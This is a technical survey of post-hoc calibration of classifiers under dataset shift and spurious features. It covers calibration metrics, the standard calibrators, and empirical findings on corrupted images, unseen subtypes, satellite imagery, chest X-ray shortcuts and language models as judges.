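# Post-hoc calibration of classifiers under dataset shift and spurious features

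## What are calibration, recalibration, dataset shift and spurious features?

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a trained classifier's predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. If a classifier gives each of 1,000 patients a 0.8 probability of having a disease, and 800 of them have it, the classifier is calibrated at 0.8. If only 600 have it, an analyst can fit a small function, called a calibrator, that turns 0.8 into 0.6 without changing the classifier. The analyst fits the calibrator on labelled cases that the classifier did not train on, and the correction holds for similar cases.

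Dataset shift occurs when a classifier is used on data from a different distribution than its training data, such as data from another hospital or year. A spurious feature, also called a shortcut, predicts the label in the training data, but its link to the label can weaken or reverse elsewhere. One example is the water behind a duck in a photograph. Dataset shift particularly harms the performance of a classifier that has learned such a feature.

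### Probabilities, logits and calibration

A probabilistic classifier takes an input x, such as an image or a patient record, and returns a probability for each possible class. A neural network first computes an unbounded raw score for each class, the logit. With two classes a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function σ turns it into the probability of the positive class:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

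Solving for z gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so the logit is the log-odds. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2.2 to a probability of 0.9. With K classes, the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities, giving class k the probability e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j). The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

A two-class model f is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s for every value s that it outputs. The idea comes from weather forecasting. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40 to 49% range, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little too low. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, so a single forecast can't be calibrated or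 miscalibrated.

With more than two classes, calibration has several definitions. Confidence calibration concerns only the predicted class, so 80% of the predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Classwise calibration requires the probabilities for each class to match that class's frequency, and full multiclass calibration requires the whole vector of probabilities to match the class frequencies jointly. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a set of 40 predictions that is classwise calibrated but not confidence-calibrated, because the predictions made with confidence 0.4 are correct only 35% of the time. Confidence calibration is the most common version in practice, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025).

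Calibration differs from accuracy, and both differ from discrimination, which is how well the scores rank positives above negatives. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose 30% of patients have a disease. A model that gives every patient a probability of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. A model that gives 0.51 to every sick patient and 0.49 to every healthy one makes no errors at a threshold of 0.5 and has an AUROC of 1, yet each of its probabilities is off by 0.49. Calibration also doesn't make a prediction safe to act on. Moreo (2025) points out in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that someone who acts on a calibrated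 probability of 0.60 will still be wrong 40% of the time.

Calibrated probabilities are useful in practice because a decision-maker can weigh them directly against the harm from each kind of error. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case, the best rule is to raise the alarm only when the predicted probability is above 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. This rule assumes that cases given a probability of 0.8 turn out to be positive 80% of the time. A decision based on a wrong probability can have lower expected utility than the best possible decision, and the difference is called regret.

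### Measuring miscalibration

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram. An analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Some authors plot each point at the centre of its bin, which can misplace it horizontally by up to half a bin's width when the predictions cluster at one end of the bin. Lane recommends using the mean confidence instead, and adds error bars to show how much each point could vary by chance.

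Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. If bin b holds n_b of the N predictions, then

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

Suppose a two-class model predicts the positive class 200 times, 100 times with confidence 0.9 and 100 times with confidence 0.6. It is correct on 80 of the first hundred predictions and 60 of the second hundred. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are |0.80 − 0.90| = 0.10 and |0.60 − 0.60| = 0. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

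ECE is unreliable on small samples because it uses the absolute gap in each bin, so chance deviations in different bins cannot cancel and noise pushes the estimate upward. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 0.7, seven will be correct on average, but the number varies from sample to sample, and the expected absolute gap between observed accuracy and 0.7 is about 0.11. With 1,000 predictions in the bin, it falls to about 0.01. An ECE of 0.05 from 150 test cases spread over fifteen bins may therefore be pure noise. Wider bins reduce the noise but average overconfident and underconfident predictions together. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) identify this dependence on binning, and the resulting sensitivity to small test sets, as ECE's main limitation.

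ECE also depends on which definition is used. For one toy set of 30 three-class predictions, using five bins each time, Silva Filho and colleagues compute an ECE of 0.187 for the first class, 0.179 averaged over the classes and 0.212 for confidence. ECE values from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same definition and bins. Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics, many of them meant to fix one of these faults.

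Under any binning scheme, a model that always predicts the base rate gets a perfect ECE of 0, even though its predictions don't distinguish positive cases from negative ones. Silva Filho and colleagues therefore advise reporting ECE together with a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The two standard ones are the Brier score and log loss. With y = 1 for a positive case and y = 0 for a negative one, the Brier score is the average of (p − y)². (Brier's original version sums over the classes, which doubles the value when there are two.) Log loss is the average of −ln(p_true), where p_true is the probability that the model gave to the class that occurred. Neither needs bins, and lower is better for both. Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A prediction that gave probability 0.01 to the class that occurred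 scores 4.6 under log loss and 0.98 under the Brier score.

Both scores split into calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the frequencies observed at each score. Refinement loss is what remains after a perfect calibrator has replaced each score with its observed frequency, and it comes from giving the same score to cases with different labels. In the worked example, the Brier score of 0.205 consists of 0.005 calibration loss and 0.200 refinement loss. A calibrator that turns 0.9 into 0.8 removes the calibration loss. It cannot reduce the refinement loss, because it receives only the score and cannot distinguish between cases with the same score.

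A perfectly calibrated classifier can also make large errors on individual cases. If half of the patients with a score of 0.7 have a true risk of 0.9 and the other half have a true risk of 0.5, the score is calibrated because the average risk is 0.7, but it is off by 0.2 for every patient. This variation in true probabilities among cases with the same score causes what is called grouping loss.

### The standard calibrators

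All the common calibrators keep the model's parameters fixed and use held-out labelled data to learn a map from its scores to new probabilities. Most choose the map that minimises log loss on those data. Calibrators differ in how flexible the map is and in whether it can change anything besides the probabilities.

| Calibrator | Recalibrated probability | Can it change the ranking of cases? | Can it change the predicted class? |
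|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z / T), or softmax(z / T) for several classes | Not with two classes; with more, it can reorder cases by confidence | No |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | Not if a > 0; a negative a reverses it | Yes |
| Vector scaling | softmax(w_k z_k + b_k), with its own w_k and b_k for each class k | Yes | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | a non-decreasing step function of p | It can create ties but not reverse a pair (two classes) | Yes |
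| Beta calibration | σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c) | Not if a and b are positive | Yes |

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one fitted positive number, T. A T above 1 moves the probabilities towards an even split between the classes, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 and 1. With two classes, temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, because the formula has no intercept and dividing a logit by T doesn't change its sign. The model's accuracy at that threshold therefore stays the same. With several classes, the predicted class also stays the same, because dividing all logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest.

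Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced for support vector machines, adds the intercept b. The recalibrated probability crosses 0.5 at z = −b / a instead of at z = 0. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a logit of 1 goes from a probability of 0.73 to one of 0.38, and the prediction flips from positive to negative. The ranking of examples stays the same as long as a is positive. Some papers, including one by Roschewitz and colleagues, use the names "temperature scaling" and "Platt scaling" interchangeably, which hides this difference. The difference matters whenever a model's probabilities are too high or too low overall, and not only too extreme or too close to 0.5.

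Vector scaling extends Platt scaling to multiple classes by giving each class its own slope and intercept. It can raise one class's probability relative to another's and so change the predicted class.

Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function that minimises the squared error between the recalibrated probabilities and the labels, without assuming a formula for its shape. The flat steps give some distinct scores the same probability, which can change AUROC slightly. With several classes, the common method fits one function per class against all the others and then normalises the results, which can change the predicted class. The variant that Roschewitz and colleagues use leaves the predicted class unchanged.

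Beta calibration has three parameters and works on the probability p. When a = b, it reduces to σ(a · logit + c), which is Platt scaling on the logit, and if c = 0 as well, it is temperature scaling with T = 1 / a. Letting a and b differ lets the correction be stronger near 0 than near 1, or the reverse. Setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a model that is already calibrated can remain calibrated. Platt scaling on logits, the usual form for neural networks, can also leave them unchanged, with slope 1 and intercept 0. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that Platt scaling will spoil an already calibrated classifier, but this applies to the version that feeds probabilities into the sigmoid.

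In the worked example, the more flexible methods calibrate the model better than temperature scaling does. The model is overconfident at 0.9 and well calibrated at 0.6, and a single temperature cannot lower the first confidence without lowering the second. Minimising log loss gives T ≈ 1.54, which moves 0.9 to 0.81 and 0.6 to 0.57 and cuts ECE from 0.05 to 0.02. Platt scaling (with a ≈ 0.55 and b ≈ 0.18) and isotonic regression both recover the true accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 exactly. On real data, more flexible methods can overfit because the calibration set is usually small.

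### Overconfidence in neural networks

Post-hoc calibration became a large topic in deep learning after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that modern networks were more accurate than older ones but less well calibrated. Work from 2005 had found that neural networks typically produced well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet.

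They linked the change to larger models and weaker regularisation but did not claim that these caused it. They suggest that because training minimises log loss, a large network that already classifies nearly every training example correctly can lower its loss further only by becoming more confident. Late in one of their training runs, test error still fell from 29% to 27%, but the network's probabilities got worse, which raised its log loss on the test set.

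Temperature scaling, a simple remedy, cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 5.5% to 1.9%. Vector scaling did about equally well because its fitted slopes were nearly identical across classes. Matrix scaling, which replaces the separate slopes with a full matrix of weights, overfitted so badly on CIFAR-100 that it raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.5%. Gains were small or absent where ECE was already low. On Reuters news articles, for example, it rose from 0.85% to 0.91%.

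Later models do not all follow the 2017 pattern. Overconfidence is common in neural networks, but it does not necessarily grow with their size. Lane cites work by Minderer and colleagues showing that a network's architecture matters more for calibration than its size, and that recent models, especially ones without convolutions, are among the best calibrated. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pre-trained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

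Guo and colleagues also state the assumption, made in most of the early literature, that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

### Types of dataset shift

The model is trained on data from the source distribution P and used on data from the target distribution Q. The main types of shift differ in which part of the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y changes.

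| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) changes; P(Y given X) stays fixed | A clinic sees more old patients, but patients with the same record are ill as often as before |
| Label shift | P(Y) changes; P(X given Y) stays fixed | A pandemic makes pneumonia more common, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray |
| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of known groups change; each group stays the same inside | Waterbirds photographed on land go from 1% of the images to 25% |
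| Change in the label given the input | P(Y given X) changes | A hospital tightens its definition of a disease, and a scan that counted as positive now counts as negative |

Covariate shift can make a calibrated model miscalibrated, even though the probability of the label given the input stays the same. A model that output exactly that probability would stay calibrated, but a calibrated model doesn't necessarily do so. In the earlier example, half the patients with a score of 0.7 had a true risk of 0.9 and half had a true risk of 0.5. If the lower-risk group makes up 80% of the patients with that score at a new clinic, then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58% of the patients with that score are ill, so the score is now overconfident even though no individual patient's risk has changed.

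Under label shift, even the true probabilities change. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) gives the example of a disease model moved to a hospital where the same diseases occur at different rates. Bayes' rule multiplies each patient's odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. If prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, that ratio is 1/9, so a calibrated probability of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 0.31 (odds of 4 to 9).

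Researchers sometimes disagree about how to classify a shift. Moreo objects to a paper that classifies a change in class proportions as covariate shift, arguing that only the class frequencies have changed. Real shifts also usually combine several types. Roschewitz and colleagues study chest X-rays from two American collections that differ in scanners, patient population and disease prevalence.

### Spurious features and groups

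The standard artificial example of a spurious feature is the background in Waterbirds, a dataset for classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. In the training data, waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds mostly on land, so the background predicts the label even though it is not part of the bird.

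Label and background together define four groups. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that the two groups in which bird and background match hold 3,498 and 1,057 of the 4,795 training images. The two mismatched groups hold 184 images of landbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every mismatched one.

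Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model with standard empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss on the training data without correcting for groups. It reached 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy. How much a model relies on the background depends on how well the background predicts the label. Kirichenko and colleagues found worst-group accuracies of 91.9% when backgrounds were balanced, 73.8% when 95% of them matched the bird and 38.4% when all of them did. Sagawa and colleagues' 60.0% also came from data where 95% of backgrounds matched, so the details of training matter too.

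Sagawa and colleagues describe the shifts such a model may face as new mixtures of the same groups, which makes them subpopulation shifts. Waterbirds includes one, as *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) notes that the imbalance between groups differs between the training and test sets. The label for a given image stays the same under this shift, since a duck is a waterbird on any background. However, the probability of the label given the background changes, and a model that relies on the background bases its predicted probabilities on that relationship.

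The best-known natural example of a spurious feature comes from medicine. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, commonly treated with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, although 80% of those in the test set had one. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

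Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, found the same pattern in models trained on another collection, CheXpert. The AUROC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. The gap was smaller in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), where simple classifiers on top of MedCLIP, a medical image model, scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

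Work on chest drains often defines groups by the spurious feature alone (drain or no drain), while work on Waterbirds defines them by both the feature and the label. Grouping by the feature alone shows the link to calibration. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a pneumothorax classifier on data in which drains and disease were correlated, then tested it on a set with equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and disease status. The classifier was overconfident for patients with a drain and underconfident for patients without one.

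A simplified example shows why. Half the patients are sick, 75% of the sick and 25% of the healthy have a drain, and the classifier detects only drains. Among patients with a drain 75% are sick, and among the rest 25% are, so standard training leads the classifier to output 0.75 and 0.25. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated on the source distribution, both overall and within each of the two groups. Multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of a large family of subgroups at once, would reveal the problem only if the family included subgroups defined by something other than the drain, such as patients with a visibly collapsed lung. At a hospital where drains are equally common among the sick and the healthy, half the patients in each group are sick. The classifier's probabilities are then 0.25 too high for patients with a drain and 0.25 too low for the rest, and its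 AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

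## How much does calibration error rise when the data shift?

Calibration error usually rises when the data shift, because a model's accuracy falls faster than its confidence. The measured rise ranges from less than one percentage point, for a language model switched from one set of science questions to another, to more than 35 points, for satellite images under simulated cloud. Recalibrating on source data usually removes part of the error, but sometimes it removes none or adds to it.

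ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a bound of this kind in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. If a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals the gap. Suppose this holds before and after a shift, and the model has an accuracy of 90% and an average confidence of 92% on source data, so its ECE is 2%. If accuracy then falls by 30 points and average confidence by only 10, ECE rises to 22%.

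### Corrupted images and ad clicks

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of calibration methods under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They tested both on images damaged in 16 ways, such as by blurring, at five severities each. The damage doesn't change the correct labels. They fitted the temperature once, on undamaged validation images.

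They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online adverts, using 37 million records from the advertising company Criteo. They simulated shift by giving each categorical feature a fixed probability of being replaced with a random value, and raised that probability to make the shift more severe.

The table gives the quartiles of ECE across all shifted versions of each dataset. The ensemble column gives the ECE of the averaged predictions of ten networks, each trained from different random initial weights.

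| Data | Quartile | Unadjusted | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lower | 5.7% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| | Median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| | Upper | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | Lower | 5.7% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| | Median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| | Upper | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Criteo | Lower | 4.1% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| | Median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| | Upper | 13.5% | 14.9% | 14.1% |

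On images, temperature scaling worked well under mild corruption but less well as severity rose. On ImageNet, it cut the lower quartile of expected calibration error (ECE) by 46% but the upper quartile by only 21%. On ad-click data, it raised ECE at every quartile and worsened the Brier score.

Ensembles did much better than temperature scaling on heavily corrupted images, though not on ad clicks by this measure. They require training several networks, so they are not a form of post-hoc recalibration. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not bring a similar improvement under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensembles' larger total size doesn't seem to explain their advantage.

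Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on source data does not usually carry over to shifted data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compares architectures instead of calibration methods and reports a more favourable pattern. They tested 180 image classifiers on ImageNet and on several shifted versions of it, including drawings and sculptures of the same classes, corrupted photographs, and photographs that an older network tends to misclassify.

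ECE rose with the severity of corruption, but more slowly for the vision transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, two designs without convolutions, than for the other families. This was true before and after temperature scaling. Within a family, larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images, but better calibrated under heavy corruption. The models that best combined accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also did so on the naturally shifted sets.

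A model can also have a low ECE under shift because its initial underconfidence offsets a drift towards overconfidence. Most of the models were slightly overconfident on clean images and became more so under corruption. The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family was underconfident on clean images, so the same drift at first improved its calibration. After Minderer and colleagues removed the initial underconfidence with temperature scaling, its ECE rose with corruption severity, like the other models'.

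They traced the anomaly to label smoothing, a training method that replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower one. They trained models with different amounts of smoothing. The smoothed models had the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but afterward the model without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

### Unseen subtypes of known classes

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) studies a shift in which every image looks normal, unlike a corrupted image. For example, a classifier might learn the class "bear" from photographs of two kinds of bear and then be tested on other kinds. The correct label is still "bear", and the classifier doesn't have to identify the kind.

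Su and colleagues built five such tests. ImageNet-25 has 25 broad classes, with 383 subtypes in the training data and 3,872 others kept for testing. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 have two subtypes per class that are seen in training and two that are not. iNaturalist-25 uses 25 biological orders as classes, with 3,427 seen species and the same number of unseen ones. The fifth test groups the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20. The team trained five architectures from scratch on each of the first four datasets and two on CIFAR-100.

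On unseen subtypes, ECE rose by 5 to 28 points across all models and datasets. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points in every dataset except iNaturalist-25, where it fell by 7 to 13, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all five datasets. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7% and average confidence from 93.4% to 82.3%, so ECE rose from 2.5% to 21.7%.

Upward bias in ECE does not explain the rise here, because log loss and the Brier score, which need no bins, also got worse for all 22 combinations of model and dataset. Such bias could in principle produce part of a measured rise, since Minderer and colleagues show that it tends to grow as accuracy falls towards 50%.

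Su and colleagues then asked whether any shift that reduces accuracy this much would leave confidence so high. They corrupted the images of seen subtypes in 15 ways at five severities. For each corruption, they estimated the severity at which a ResNet-50's accuracy fell as much as it had on unseen subtypes, and recorded how much its confidence fell there. They excluded corruptions that could not be matched, which left only three on iNaturalist-25.

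Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption and by 9.9 points on unseen subtypes, while accuracy fell by about 28 points in both cases. The network was therefore overconfident under both shifts, but much more so on normal-looking images of unseen subtypes.

This difference may be specific to models trained from scratch on broad labels. When Su and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on the finer ImageNet classes, its confidence fell by nearly the same amount for each point of accuracy lost on unseen subtypes (0.52 points) as under corruption (0.56 points). Pre-training also reduced the rise in ECE on ImageNet-25 from 19.2 to 12.8 points. Pre-training might also explain why the study's results seem to conflict with the earlier ones for transformers. ViT had the largest rise in ECE on ImageNet-25 and Living-17 in this study, and nearly the largest on Nonliving-26,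 but Minderer and colleagues had tested ViTs pre-trained on very large image collections.

Su and colleagues also fitted two calibrators on held-out images of the seen subtypes and applied them to images of the unseen subtypes. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Seen ECE, unadjusted | Unseen ECE, unadjusted | Unseen ECE, temperature scaling | Unseen ECE, vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
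| ImageNet-25 | 2.5% | 21.7% | 17.8% | 16.6% |
| Living-17 | 4.5% | 27.6% | 19.6% | 25.3% |
| Nonliving-26 | 4.4% | 26.5% | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| iNaturalist-25 | 10.3% | 19.3% | 8.3% | 12.5% |

Temperature scaling cut ECE on unseen subtypes by 18 to 57%. On seen subtypes it brought ECE down to between 1.4% and 2.2%, so the problem would have seemed solved to anyone checking only source data. It reduced the ECE gap between seen and unseen subtypes for all five architectures on all four datasets, but never closed it.

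Vector scaling did worse than temperature scaling on three of the four datasets. Su and colleagues suggest that it may overfit the seen subtypes. On Living-17, vector scaling also did worse on new images of the *seen* subtypes, with an ECE of 3.7% against 2.2%, so part of the problem is ordinary overfitting to a small calibration set. The difference was much larger on unseen subtypes, at 5.7 points.

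### Satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found that temperature scaling gave no benefit under simulated cloud. They compared 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were pre-trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pre-trained on ordinary photographs, and one was a simple untrained baseline. Lehmann and colleagues kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output for four sets of satellite and aerial scenes. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, then tested the classifiers under simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five severities.

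On clean images, average ECE was 3.4% for the satellite encoders and 3.8% for the general-purpose ones. At the middle severity of cloud, average accuracy over all 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34%. ECE rose to 40.0% for the satellite encoders and 24.1% for the general-purpose ones. After temperature scaling, these ECEs were 40.3% and 25.1%.

Averaging five linear classifiers reduced the error somewhat at the middle severity, but it remained large. A Gaussian process classifier, which accounts for uncertainty in its fit, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but raised it from 3.6% to 10.8% on clean images.

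Lehmann and colleagues offer a possible reason why the satellite encoders were more overconfident. Corrupting the image changed their outputs less, and the classifier's confidence hardly fell when the outputs did change. A classifier is unlikely to become less confident if the encoder's output barely changes. The evidence is correlational, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, made the fewest confident errors of this kind even though its outputs were also fairly stable.

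Calibration on clean images barely predicted which encoder would be best calibrated under cloud. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two orderings was 0.07 at the middle severity, where 1 would mean the same order. In Minderer and colleagues' study, by contrast, the models that were best calibrated on ImageNet remained so on shifted images. The results likely differ because the encoders in the satellite study had very similar calibration on clean images, so small differences could reorder them. The models in the ImageNet study were more varied, ranging from AlexNet, a 2012 network, to large modern transformers.

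### Language models outside their tuning domain

A language model's high calibration error on a new task does not necessarily come from the shift. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open model, on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, then tested it on other question sets without recalibrating it.

| Test set | ECE after tuning on ARC-Easy | ECE after tuning on the same set | Accuracy after tuning on ARC-Easy |
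|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 6.5% | 6.5% | 92.8% |
| SciQ | 6.7% | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.3% | 17.2% | 79.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.4% | – | 72.1% |

Most of the difference in ECE between the test sets comes from how hard their questions are. ECE was almost three times as high on ARC-Challenge as on ARC-Easy, but it was still 17.2% when Xie and colleagues tuned the model on ARC-Challenge itself, so the change of domain added only about one point. On SciQ, the change of domain added 0.3 points.

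The model's confidence also seems to have barely changed with that difficulty. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 99% on SciQ, 98% on ARC-Challenge and 97% on CommonsenseQA, while its accuracy varied by 20 points across the three.

Afrin and Shihab looked at larger changes of task. They studied language models as judges, which read another model's answer and give the probability that it is correct. The eight tasks included mathematics, summarisation and writing code. The main experiment used eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and covered 448 transfers of a judge from one task to another.

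The judges' unadjusted probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414 on the new task, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the old task was harmful in 34% of transfers. The calibration and test sets had only 24 cases each, so the results of individual transfers are noisy.

The change in accuracy between two tasks correlated only weakly with how badly a calibrator transferred (0.25, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.55), and the correlation fell to 0.09 when the judges assessed answers from a second model. Accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration error, even if the scores keep the same distribution. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a score of 0 and the other half a score of 1, and half of all answers are correct. The calibration error is 0 if the scores match correctness perfectly and 0.5 if they are unrelated to it.

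Shift can also make a classifier underconfident. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish classifier for unsafe text whose probabilities were too low on text from a new domain. Platt scaling fitted on the original domain raised its macro F1 (classification performance averaged over categories) only from 0.178 to 0.218. Thresholds chosen on the new test set itself gave 0.603. F1 measures decisions, not calibration, but low probabilities affect it because they leave unsafe texts below the threshold.

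### Why recalibration on source data falls short

A calibrator fitted on source data corrects the classifier's average overconfidence on that data. The fit uses no information about the shift, so the calibrator applies the same correction to new data whether the shift is small or large.

Suppose a two-class model makes every prediction on source data with confidence 0.95 and is right 90% of the time. The temperature that corrects this is

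T = ln(0.95 / 0.05) / ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.94 / 2.20 ≈ 1.34

On new data, the model's confidence is 92% and its accuracy is 70%. Dividing its logits by 1.34, the temperature fitted on source data, lowers the confidence to 86% and shrinks the gap from 22 points to 16. A temperature of about 2.9 would close the gap. If the model had been calibrated on source data, the fitted temperature would have been 1 and the gap would have stayed at 22 points. If it had been underconfident there, the fitted temperature would have been below 1 and the gap would have grown. This is one way temperature scaling can make calibration worse, as it did on ad clicks.

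On unseen subtypes, temperature scaling helped more when the network was worse calibrated on seen subtypes. It cut the unseen ECE by 18% on ImageNet-25, where the seen ECE was 2.5%, and by 29% on Living-17 and Nonliving-26, where the seen ECE was about 4.5%. On iNaturalist-25, where the seen ECE was 10.3%, it cut the unseen ECE by 57%. The satellite classifiers had a low ECE on clean images, so temperature scaling had little to correct.

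Su and colleagues tested whether a single temperature could correct the error by fitting one on the unseen subtypes themselves, using labels that would not be available in practice. The fitted temperature was 2 to 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 on seen subtypes, and it reduced the ECE on unseen subtypes to between 2% and 5%. The same temperature made the model underconfident on seen subtypes, which raised the ECE there to about 10%.

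Using different temperatures for images of seen and unseen subtypes would require telling them apart, and the model's confidence is a poor guide. A confidence threshold that flagged 5% of seen-subtype images flagged only 12 to 16% of unseen-subtype images on the three ImageNet-based datasets, and 6% on iNaturalist-25.

Even with the right temperature, the ResNet-50's confidence would separate its correct predictions from its errors less well on unseen subtypes. On ImageNet-25, the AUROC for this separation fell from 0.93 on seen subtypes to 0.78 on unseen ones, which makes it harder to decide which cases to defer to a person. Su and colleagues argue that temperature scaling can't repair this because it preserves the order of the confidences. It can change that order somewhat when there are more than two classes, but a single parameter can do little to restore information that the model's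 confidence lacks.

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that fitting the temperature on one dataset is a bigger drawback for language models than it was for specialised classifiers. One temperature may be enough for a classifier that does one task, but a language model answers many kinds of question, and a temperature fitted on one kind can be wrong for another. They propose changing the model's training so that it needs less correction on each new task.

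### Where shift does little harm

Calibration error rose least where accuracy fell least. On iNaturalist-25, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points on unseen species and ECE rose by 5 to 9 points. The training data averaged about 137 species per order, so a new species was more likely to resemble one seen in training.

Classes in ImageNet-25 with more subtypes in training also tended to be less overconfident on unseen subtypes, with a rank correlation of −0.82 across the 25 classes. The "dog" class had 117 subtypes in training, and its ECE rose only from 1.4% on seen subtypes to 2.2% on unseen ones. The "big cat" class had three, and its ECE rose from 2% to 81% as its accuracy fell from 96% to 5%.

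Su and colleagues tested whether variety itself was responsible by changing the number of subtypes per class while keeping the number of training images per class fixed. ECE was 30.6 points higher on unseen subtypes than on seen ones with one subtype per class, and 22.6 points higher with four.

Calibration error also depends on the type of corruption. In the satellite study, average accuracy at the middle severity was 66% under motion blur, 34% under cloud and 15% under sensor noise. Under that blur, 13 of the 16 encoders still had an ECE below 20%, and one large vision transformer had an ECE of 4%.

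## Can a calibrator be made to hold up without data from the new distribution?

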